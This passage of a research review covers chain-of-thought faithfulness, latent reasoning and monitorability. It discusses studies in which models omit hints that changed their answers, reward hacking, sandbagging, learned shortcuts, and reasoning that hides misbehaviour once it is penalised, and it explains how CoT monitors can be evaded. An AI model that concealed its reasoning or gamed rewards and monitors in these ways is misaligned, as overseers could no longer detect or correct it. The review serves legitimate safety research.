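The keyword search and Sonnet differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet classified responses by whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. Young reports a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. No single disclosure rate therefore describes a model, but both studies found that R1 sometimes left out influences that had changed its answer.

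*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, the paper replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to the original answer. This is a good reply to the claim that such text has no effect on the answer, but the text still omits the hint's influence.

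Step labels can catch some of these cases, because an argument for a wrong answer has to contain a false premise or an invalid step. A careful labeller could reject it without knowing about the hint. If the hint points to the right answer, the written steps can all be valid. The labeller would then give the solution full marks even if the model had relied on the hint, although the supervisor wanted it to solve the problem from its premises. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

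### Training on altered traces

If models learn a method from the meaning of the steps in their training data, then meaningless steps should teach them much less. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their training traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that ranks each cell $n$ by

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. The trace records every cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes exploring. A program can replay these records and find any illegal operation, which nobody can do for ordinary prose.

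The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In the swapped data, every maze kept its correct solution but had a different maze's trace. On mazes without loops, a model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes with loops, a model trained on correct traces solved 56.2%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

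Reinforcement learning on the final path didn't restore the traces' meaning. For the model trained on correct traces of looped mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a growing share of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

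The result shows that a model can benefit from traces without their intended meaning, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. The validity test is also strict, because a single illegal operation invalidates a trace that may be thousands of tokens long. Even so, before reinforcement learning, 97.7% of the correct answers on mazes without loops came with a fully valid trace. Testing whether that model used its trace would require corrupting the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

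Results from models this small may not hold for large ones either. The small models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were trained on a single task, so those tokens had no other meaning for them to draw on. A large model has already been trained on a lot of text in which a number written on one line matters on the next. The small models also learned to produce traces by imitation, whereas R1-Zero's training reinforced whatever text preceded a right answer. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that such text need not have interpretable meaning, not that it never can. They did get broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on language.

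Other experiments with pretrained models mostly agree:

- In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), incorrect traces gave the best final answers on one question-answering dataset and comparable ones on two others, although correct traces produced more accurate intermediate steps.
- *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) corrupted 70% of the digits in the training traces and lost only 4.3 points of accuracy. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps did far more damage.
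- *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces written by a stronger model could teach more than human-written ones even when they ended in wrong answers.

An exception is *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), where Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse after training on traces tied to wrong answers. But the answers in that training set were wrong too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the steps.

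A pretrained model can already do arithmetic, so it may learn the layout of a solution from the corrupted traces and supply correct numbers itself. If accuracy rises after training on a prescribed method, a supervisor therefore has less reason to conclude that the model adopted the method. It may have learned only the length and order of the steps.

### When a problem needs more than one pass

There is a structural reason to expect some text to matter. Forty-one researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set it out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Their argument starts from the fact that a result near a Transformer's top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Reading more tokens adds parallel work, but only writing them lengthens the chain of operations in which each depends on the last. With $L$ layers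 and $n$ written tokens, the longest chain is about

$$(n+1)L$$

layer updates. A 60-layer model that needs 600 dependent updates must therefore write at least nine tokens before it can answer.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that sufficiently difficult tasks force a Transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory. They expect people to be able to read it, because models learn from human language. They don't claim that the architecture guarantees readability, or that every relevant consideration will appear in the chain of thought.

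The corruption tests fit the argument, since models relied more on the text when problems were hard for them. The filler token results fit it too, because a fixed row of dots carries no result back to the bottom layer, so it can add parallel work but not a longer chain of computation. The gains from filler tokens suggest that some frontier models can do more without meaningful text than a reader might assume, which makes it harder to say when a task is difficult enough to need written steps. Using a hint may take very little computation, so a model that uses one without mentioning it doesn't contradict the argument.

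The path through the maze is itself a written sequence of moves, so a model given swapped traces may have done the necessary serial work while writing the path. It may also have used the irrelevant trace as filler, or learned something general about mazes from it during training. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so swapped traces aren't a clear counterexample.

A more direct challenge comes from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that text leaves out important influences only when the model could have answered without it. Bürger and colleagues used cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. One task was to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's symptoms, test results and other details.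 They removed one detail at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought with and without it. If the model is right with probability $p_1$ when the detail is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, the detail must have influenced at least

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the right answers. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, that share is 20%.

For Qwen3 8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and a detail recorded as "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either one. To see when the influence entered, Bürger and colleagues kept the reasoning written without the detail and added the detail only when the model answered. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence had therefore entered while the model was writing its reasoning, by biasing steps that appeared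 to be about something else.

These steps were necessary but incomplete. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, but haven't tested this. They also assume that any detail with a substantial effect is important enough to mention. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score by listing every detail as influential.

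The structural argument supports step-level supervision most strongly for long calculations, where each step uses the previous result and the model can't compute the whole chain in one pass. It helps much less with a small bias spread across many steps, even if each step is valid.

### What would settle the question

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have no gold-standard measure of faithfulness when they don't know the model's underlying reasoning. Lanham and colleagues identified the same obstacle in 2023. A decisive experiment would need problems with known intermediate values and separate interventions on the text and the hidden states.

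The most useful test for someone who wants to control the method would be to train two copies of a model to solve the same problems in different ways. One copy would learn to work out 17 × 6 as 60 + 42, and the other as 120 − 18. Researchers would then change the first copy's "42" to "48" and block its access to the original factors so that it couldn't recalculate. If the model uses the written steps to calculate its answer, the answer to the pens problem should change from 49 to 52. Changing the corresponding hidden value but not the text would show whether the model was also storing the number separately.

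The researchers would repeat this on chains of three steps and of several thousand, with both small and frontier models. They would also compare the copies' mistakes on unfamiliar problems, since copies that used different methods should tend to make different mistakes. If the copies wrote different steps but made the same mistakes and ignored the edits, the labels would have changed only what the copies wrote.

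## What models trained by latent objectives compute

By the last stage of Coconut's training, the vectors can encode anything that leads to the right answer. The model might learn a better method than people would have written down, but it might equally learn a strategy that nobody intended.

That worry covers three possibilities. The model may use a shortcut, getting the right answer from a cue that happens to work in training, such as a phrase that usually accompanies a certain answer. It may use a correct method that people can't easily decode. For example, it could solve the pens problem as 17 × 3 − 2 = 49, by giving each school half of every box and then taking away half of the breakages. A researcher who searched the hidden states for 102 or 98 would find neither. Or the model may have a hidden aim, a goal that the developers didn't intend and that it pursues across situations, giving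 right answers only when they serve that goal.

Researchers can expose a shortcut by changing the cue it relies on. A correct method keeps working on new problems, even if it is hard to read. To find a hidden aim, researchers would need to test the model in situations where that aim and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

### Apparent search and decoded arithmetic

Two patterns led researchers to think that models do real reasoning in their latent vectors. In Coconut, Hao and colleagues saw probability spread over several possible next steps and then concentrate, as it would in a search that follows several paths at once. In CODI, Shen and colleagues passed the latent vectors through the model's output layer and found intermediate results from the written solution, as if the model stored its working there. On the pens problem, that would mean reading 102 from one vector and 98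 from a later one.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether these patterns depend on the mechanisms that were supposed to explain them. They trained GPT-2 models on the logic task ProsQA and on GSM8K, and added two controls. One control went through Coconut's training stages with learned filler tokens in place of the vectors, so it never fed a hidden state back in as input. The other kept the vectors but drew examples from other training stages 30% of the time.

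The filler model reproduced Coconut's search pattern without any feedback. The model with mixed stages had feedback but showed the opposite pattern, with probability on the candidate steps starting high and falling as the reasoning went deeper. On arithmetic, the filler model's states matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although it solved only 26.4% of the problems and CODI solved 41.8%. In every model, the order of the vectors soon stopped matching the order of the written steps. Hao, Shen and their colleagues described real patterns, but a model can show them without the proposed mechanism. Training on written solutions or the method of decoding might produce them.

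*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tested the search claim on a GPT-2 version of Coconut with improved training. The model did the first few steps of each GSM8K problem in latent vectors, then generated 100 randomly sampled text completions. In the control, the model wrote those first steps in text.

| First steps | Different next steps | At least one right answer in 100 | Most common answer right |
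|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 18.8 | 82.3% | 44.2% |
| One written | 3.7 | 62.2% | 44.1% |
| Five latent | 15.8 | 69.1% | 39.4% |
| Five written | 1.3 | 44.1% | 43.6% |

Latent steps kept many more continuations open, as Coconut's designers had hoped, but the model was no better at picking the right one. The paper argues that a true breadth-first search would accumulate possibilities with each step, whereas the number of continuations soon fell. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a search that discards dead ends would also narrow, and Hao and colleagues had treated narrowing as evidence of search. The variety of continuations is also as ambiguous as the spread of probability in Coconut, since a vector that vaguely represented a single path could produce it.

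### Removing or replacing the vectors

A more direct test is to take the vectors away. Aswal and colleagues did this to the finished models and measured accuracy again.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
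| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Without its vectors, Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic, so the vectors do contribute to its answers there. Part of the drop may come from testing the model in a situation that was absent from its training. On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI did just as well without their vectors. The model with mixed stages did better on arithmetic without its vectors, perhaps because it went back to writing out its steps. Its training had included written solutions throughout. The improved Coconut in the sampling experiment was also trained this way, and it wrote out the remaining steps when it had fewer latent ones.

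A model that can answer without its latent vectors may still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues copied some of the hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another with a different answer. On ProsQA, copying the latent steps barely restored the first problem's output. On arithmetic, in Coconut, its mixed-stage version and CODI, copying all the latent steps together restored more of that output than any other replacement did.

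Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within each vector that affected the loss most. On arithmetic, deleting these directions lowered accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions did almost nothing. On ProsQA, deleting them made no difference, but amplifying them strongly in Coconut changed more answers than amplifying random ones did, so the vectors could affect the answer even though the model didn't need them. They conclude that a latent step's influence is a matter of degree, so it isn't enough to ask only whether the model uses the step.

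*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tested noise instead of removal, adding random noise about 100 times as large as a typical latent vector just before the model answered. As a control, the study did the same to the last token of a written chain of thought. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B. CoLaR resembles SIM-CoT, but its target for each latent step is the average of five tokens' representations instead of text.

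| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written steps | 61.7% | 0.03% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

A model that lost its reasoning and guessed would still score about 50% on ProsQA, because each question offers two answers. With written reasoning, the model scored 0.4% under noise, which suggests that the noise stopped it from producing a usable answer. The paper instead treats this collapse as a sign that the model depended on its steps. High scores under noise are easier to interpret, because they mean that the model didn't depend on whatever the noise destroyed.

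The paper calls this behaviour a shortcut and suggests that ProsQA's repetitive structure lets a model rely on surface cues, but none of these studies identified the cue. The model might instead follow the chain of facts correctly in its ordinary layers while it reads the question, which would be a valid method in an unexpected place. In one ProsQA example, the tokens that received the most attention during the answer all came from the question, which fits both explanations. Testing the model on longer chains than any in training would help to distinguish them, since a general method should still work and a surface cue should fail. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) claims in its title that latent reasoning models discover a recurrent search algorithm that generalises to greater depth.

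In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a swap test on four larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 MMLU questions, they replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for a different question. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. Swapping latent vectors changed accuracy by less than 4 points, although 8% to 23% of the individual answers changed.

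That is a large difference, but the models had learned to use their vectors on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, while MMLU mainly tests knowledge. Those vectors may not have helped much with exam questions. The result therefore shows that latent reasoning didn't transfer to MMLU, but it is weaker evidence about tasks like the ones the models were trained on.

### Planted cues and stronger supervision

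The clearest evidence that models learn shortcuts comes from experiments that deliberately put one in the training data. Zhang and colleagues used Coconut's method to train Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions, arranged so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. The test questions had no such bias. When the trained model answered a test question incorrectly, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

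They then used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. They placed a long text about the correct answer before each training question, without identifying it as the answer. A model trained this way scored nearly 100% when the added text described the right answer, 13% with no added text, and almost 0% when the text described a wrong answer. A model trained without the texts scored slightly above 60% in all three tests.

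Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the latent vectors because the model followed misleading texts much more often from the second round of training, when the vectors first replaced written steps. After the first round, 20% of its errors on questions with misleading texts matched those texts, and from the second round on, nearly all did. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the cue. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it didn't include a model trained on the same data with written steps throughout. It shows that a model with latent steps can learn a shortcut, as can a model that reasons in writing and is trained on outcomes.

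*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* reports that stronger supervision of the vectors reduces shortcuts but also reduces the variety of paths that a vector can keep open. With no latent steps, CODI, which the paper classes as weakly supervised, still solved about 30% of GSM8K problems, while the more strongly supervised CoLaR solved almost none and fell to the level of guessing on ProsQA.

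The evidence on variety is thinner. The researchers sampled 100 final answers per problem and counted how many were different:

| Training | Supervision | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Coconut | Weak | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | Weak | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 3.2 | 7.6 |

On GPT-2, the trade-off comes almost entirely from CoLaR, which was also by far the least accurate method. On Llama, both strongly supervised methods gave more variety than CODI. SIM-CoT is another exception on ProsQA, where it scored 97.6% under noise, since its step targets didn't make the model depend on its vectors. How strongly a method supervises the vectors seems to matter less than what the supervision targets and whether the task can be solved without them.

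Coconut's original training allowed models to bypass their vectors, but developers can prevent this with two changes to the training. The researchers kept examples from earlier stages in the later ones, and in the early stages they scored only the next written step, so that the model saw the final answer less often. With both changes, GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA without noise fell from 97.8% to 93.6%. With noise it fell to 4.4%, which shows that the model now relied on its vectors. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 90%. Keeping the earlier examples also raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1%.

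### Where the Hierarchical Reasoning Model gets its score

A developer can also misjudge which part of a system produces its results. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network of 27 million parameters that refines a hidden state through a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* reports a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid.

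ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured HRM's score at 32% on puzzles it keeps private, then tested which parts of the system contributed to that score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary Transformer of the same size, with everything else unchanged, came within about 5 points of HRM, so the two-speed design contributed little. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered more. One extra round added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score of a single round.

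Most of that benefit came from using the extra rounds during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. The extra rounds improved the weights, and the trained model needed few of them to answer.

ARC Prize also trained HRM only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would face, leaving out 560 other puzzles, and it still scored 31%. When HRM answers, it receives the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the examples. It must have learned in training which rule goes with that code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code is new. A successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, depends on the codes just as heavily. When *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the correct code with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero.

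The network stores a separate rule for each puzzle and finds that rule mostly during training, so this isn't the general reasoning that the name suggests. The network still had to apply each rule to a test grid that never appeared in training, so the result doesn't come from cheating.

### What happens inside a loop

A similar question applies to looped language models, whose extra passes could extend a chain of reasoning or only refine an early guess. Lu and colleagues looked for such a chain in Huginn using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a model working in order should reach 6 before 7. Huginn solved only 19% of 2,000 such problems when it had to answer immediately. From the problems it solved, they chose 67 with a single-digit intermediate result that differed from the answer. After each of 16 passes, they converted the hidden state into a ranking of possible tokens.

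The intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in rank in the early passes, and the answer generally ranked higher. Around the sixth pass the two swapped places in most problems, which might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues found no clear sequence of steps. Their method may have missed one, since the state of one layer gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" when decoded one way and digits when decoded through the model's own final layers. Lu and colleagues accept that there could be subtler reasoning.

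In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tracked the states of four looped models over 128 passes on GSM8K problems. In three of them, including Huginn, the states settled into a repeating cycle in which each layer in the loop returned to its own fixed state on every pass. The states of the fourth, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, kept drifting.

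A simplified model explains the difference. Let $x_t$ be the state after pass $t$, let $e$ be the question, which some designs supply again at every pass, and let $\rho$ be the share of the old state that carries over:

$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t+e.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.25, the distance from the final state shrinks to a quarter with each pass, and after four passes only 0.4% of it remains. If $\rho$ is 1, the state grows by $e$ with each pass and never settles. Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models with different values of $\rho$ and at most 16 passes. With $\rho$ at 0.25, predictions stayed equally good for up to 128 passes, but with $\rho$ at 1 they got worse beyond 16.

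Once a state has settled, more passes can't add steps to a calculation, but this doesn't show what the first few passes did. In most of the models, each pass went through much the same stages as a full run through an ordinary Transformer. Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) measured when each token is decided, meaning the pass after which the model's top choice never changes. In six of eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were decided after the first pass. Huginn had decided only 33% by then and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%. The number of times the top choice changed per token barely changed with problem difficulty, differing by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. Huginn was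 an exception on plain arithmetic, where longer numbers raised the number of changes per token from 1.3 to 1.7.

These averages suggest that loops mostly confirm an early choice, but they could obscure how the model handles the tokens that matter. Many tokens in any text are easy to predict, and a model might settle those on the first pass while still needing four passes for "102". *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports a comparable pattern of early choice and later confirmation in the Tiny Recursive Model on hard Sudoku puzzles, with early hypotheses followed by nearly periodic states that mainly stabilised the solution.

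A model might be able to report on passes that people can't decode. In January 2026, *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao) tested this on Ouro by asking it whether given answers were correct or safe, and by training probes to make the same judgments from its hidden states. Probes usually do better than a model's stated judgments, which suggests that its hidden states contain information missing from those judgments. The gap narrowed with more passes, partly because Ouro's stated judgments improved and partly because the probes got worse.

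In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added a vector for one of 50 concepts to the hidden state during a chosen pass and asked the model what the inserted thought was about. It could name the concept mainly when they added the vector in the last pass. Ouro's reports about its own states are therefore poor evidence about its earlier passes. Both experiments used a single model family and ran it for up to eight passes, twice as many as in training.

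### From unintended methods to unintended aims

None of these studies tested whether a model had a hidden aim. A model with an aim would change its methods to reach the same end in new situations. A preference for option C is a fixed response to a cue, and it persists even when it lowers the model's score. Neither this preference nor a failure to decode a vector is evidence of a hidden aim.

These models are also poor places to look for persistent goals. Most had between 27 million and 3.5 billion parameters, and the largest had 8 billion. Aswal and colleagues trained a separate GPT-2 with six latent steps for each task. A network that only does grade-school arithmetic has few chances to pursue one goal across different situations.

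To test large models, researchers could train four copies of one base model on the same broad mixture of tasks, some containing a planted cue. One copy would write its steps, another would have only a latent objective, a third would have a target for each latent step, and a fourth would have filler tokens in place of feedback. After training, researchers would reverse the cue, lengthen the problems well beyond the training range, and swap vectors between problems where they could predict the resulting answers. A copy that failed when the cue was reversed would have learned a shortcut. One that solved the longer problems and gave the predicted answers after a swap would have a working method, even if nobody could decode it.

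Testing for aims would need a further step, such as secretly training some copies of the model to pursue a known goal, like favouring one supplier in every purchasing task, and asking a separate team to identify those copies. If the team couldn't identify them, its failure to find a goal in the other copies would be very weak evidence that they had none.

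## Whether training on written reasoning makes it less informative

If a model pursued an aim that nobody intended, its written reasoning might be the easiest place to notice it. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in their reward, or obey an instruction planted on a website, often write down what they are doing, such as "Let's hack". A developer can have a monitor, usually a second model, read the reasoning and block the action. Alternatively, the developer can penalise such statements in training, so that the model learns to reason in a way people would approve of.

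It is hard to supervise a model's written reasoning and also keep it informative. Ought and OpenAI wanted people to score the steps because a model trained only on results may reach them by unacceptable means. Korbak and colleagues worry that if acceptable thoughts are rewarded, the model may write them regardless of what it then does, so a monitor reading them would find nothing wrong.

They want to protect monitorability, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of a model's actions, such as whether they will do harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since an honest trace in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French. It is also a weaker requirement than faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same team describes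 a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in the middle of a long multiplication. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but any monitor that knows the product can still follow it.

### What a penalty on thoughts rewards

When training scores only the answer, the written steps affect the reward only through the answer they lead to. Korbak and colleagues compare the steps to hidden states, which training also shapes only indirectly. The steps can therefore contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. If training also scores the reasoning, the steps can no longer contain these things without lowering the reward.

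Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1.0 for passing its tests by cheating and 0.4 on average for an honest attempt. The developer subtracts 0.8 whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat in the agent's reasoning. Open cheating now earns 0.2, less than honesty, but cheating that the monitor can't find in the text still earns 1.0. Raising the penalty doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. The penalty works as intended only if the model can't cheat without writing out its plan, or never happens to try doing so.

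In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised objectionable reasoning during reinforcement learning and found that a model could keep misbehaving while its reasoning stopped showing it. Ordinary training on MONA's loan task had produced much the same result.

Guan and colleagues rewarded or penalised the reasoning directly, in a setup closer to OpenAI's normal training and with models the size of its o4-mini. One run rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, largely because the model wrote much less. Another run penalised any mention of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability dropped on only one of 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect that the three topics seldom came up in training, so the penalty seldom applied.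 They tried few settings and make no strong claims.

The narrow penalty is closer to a mistake a developer might make, since nobody would reward unpredictable reasoning by accident. It did little damage, but a developer who ran only the other 12 evaluations would have seen none.

### Correct steps and bad thoughts

Korbak and colleagues use the term "process supervision" for rewards that make reasoning shorter, more valid, closer to a certain style or free of offensive content. These rewards don't all create the same incentive. Marking "17 × 6 = 104" wrong pushes the model towards writing 102, and if it needs the product for the next line, the label improves the calculation as well as the text. A penalty on "I'll copy the answer from the key" doesn't necessarily stop the copying, because the model can copy the answer without writing that sentence.

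The distinction is less clear when the model has access to an answer key. An honest trace would include "the key gives 49", which isn't a valid step in solving the pens problem. A labeller who scores soundness would reject that line but give full marks to three correct lines written to reach a copied answer. Rewarding valid steps can therefore discourage the model from disclosing the key, even though nobody intended to punish a bad thought.

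The direct evidence is about penalties on the content of reasoning. Neither Baker's experiment nor Guan's runs rewarded correct steps and then measured whether a monitor could still predict the model's behaviour. The closest test is the chess experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which rewarding true claims made the model's moves match its own analysis more often, so a reader could predict the move better from the scored reasoning. But a program checked each claim, and the positions contained no planted hint that the model could have used without mentioning it.

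CRAFT, which trains hidden states towards a "safe" region, is closer to a penalty on bad thoughts. It made written reasoning less harmful, but the score for that reasoning measures only the text, so a better score could mean that the model has stopped considering harmful plans or only that it has stopped writing them down.

Supporters of leaving reasoning unscored concede that they might be wrong. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They think a developer might reasonably choose it if it improved alignment dramatically and reduced monitorability only a little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, goes slightly further in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It accepts that future research may show that process supervision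 is the correct approach even if it degrades monitorability. For now, it advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

### Pressure that arrives through the answer

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to score higher with a reward model can change the reasoning too. Guan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Drori and colleagues in which training on final answers sometimes also affected the chain of thought.

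Korbak and colleagues describe less obvious ways that training may make reasoning less informative. If the people who rate a model's responses can see its reasoning, their preferences about that reasoning may influence the reward model, even if the reward model is never given any reasoning. A developer who uses a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks may also, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the work by Guan and colleagues, adds that a model may reach well-rewarded answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that sometimes lead to bad results.

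Training on final outputs should affect the style of a model's written reasoning less when the reward comes from an answer key than when it depends on tone. A program that checks a numerical answer doesn't reward any particular style, while a reward model that favours polite and cautious responses could make the reasoning polite and cautious too. The DeepSeek approach to mathematics and the later training that makes a model pleasant to talk to therefore probably carry different risks, even though both are "outcome" training.

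Training rules unrelated to the content of the reasoning can also push it to become less informative. A penalty on length, for example, encourages a model to compress its reasoning, which it could do by using a code more compact than ordinary language. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. In the run with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the final reasoning didn't match the output. In the run without that penalty, it did. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

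### Measuring monitorability during training

If outcome training regularly made reasoning less informative, leaving it unscored would gain little. To check, Guan and colleagues built a set of evaluations and a single score:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that the monitor doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Flagging everything scores zero, and flagging by coin toss scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because the model cheats more or less often, which may well happen during training.

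When a test uses planted hints, the monitor's sensitivity score needs an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. By the lower bound that Bürger and colleagues used, the hint caused at least 71% of those 85%, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets the full sensitivity score. In Guan and colleagues' own example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint actually causes 94% of those answers. The monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get the full score.

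Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, which trained early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not meaningfully harm monitorability, but noted that two runs are only two data points. The company says it put no direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning in such training, so the result supports leaving reasoning unscored but doesn't show what scoring it would have done.

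In the sandbagging evaluation, where the model has an incentive to answer badly on purpose, an apparent collapse in monitorability late in the o3 run was an artefact. Guan and colleagues found in their 2026 follow-up that the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor was failing to detect what was mostly random noise. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600, too few problems pass this check for the evaluation to produce a score.

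In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) repeated the measurement on two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained both models with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format, and varied the training data. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change after that peak |
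|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column reports the best point in each run, so chance fluctuations inflate its values. The averages also hide some losses. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on science alone, its monitorability fell significantly on code and on sandbagging. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following at the end of mixed training raised the peak from 0.542 to 0.639 in that model and from 0.420 to 0.566 in the smaller one, though these runs were also longer.

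The gains didn't depend on the models becoming more capable. Xiong and colleagues link them to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that answers had come to rely more on the reasoning. Most of their tests planted hints in the question, so a model could score better just by noticing and mentioning them. Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions, which is in tension with Korbak and colleagues' expectation that difficult tasks force models to write out their reasoning.

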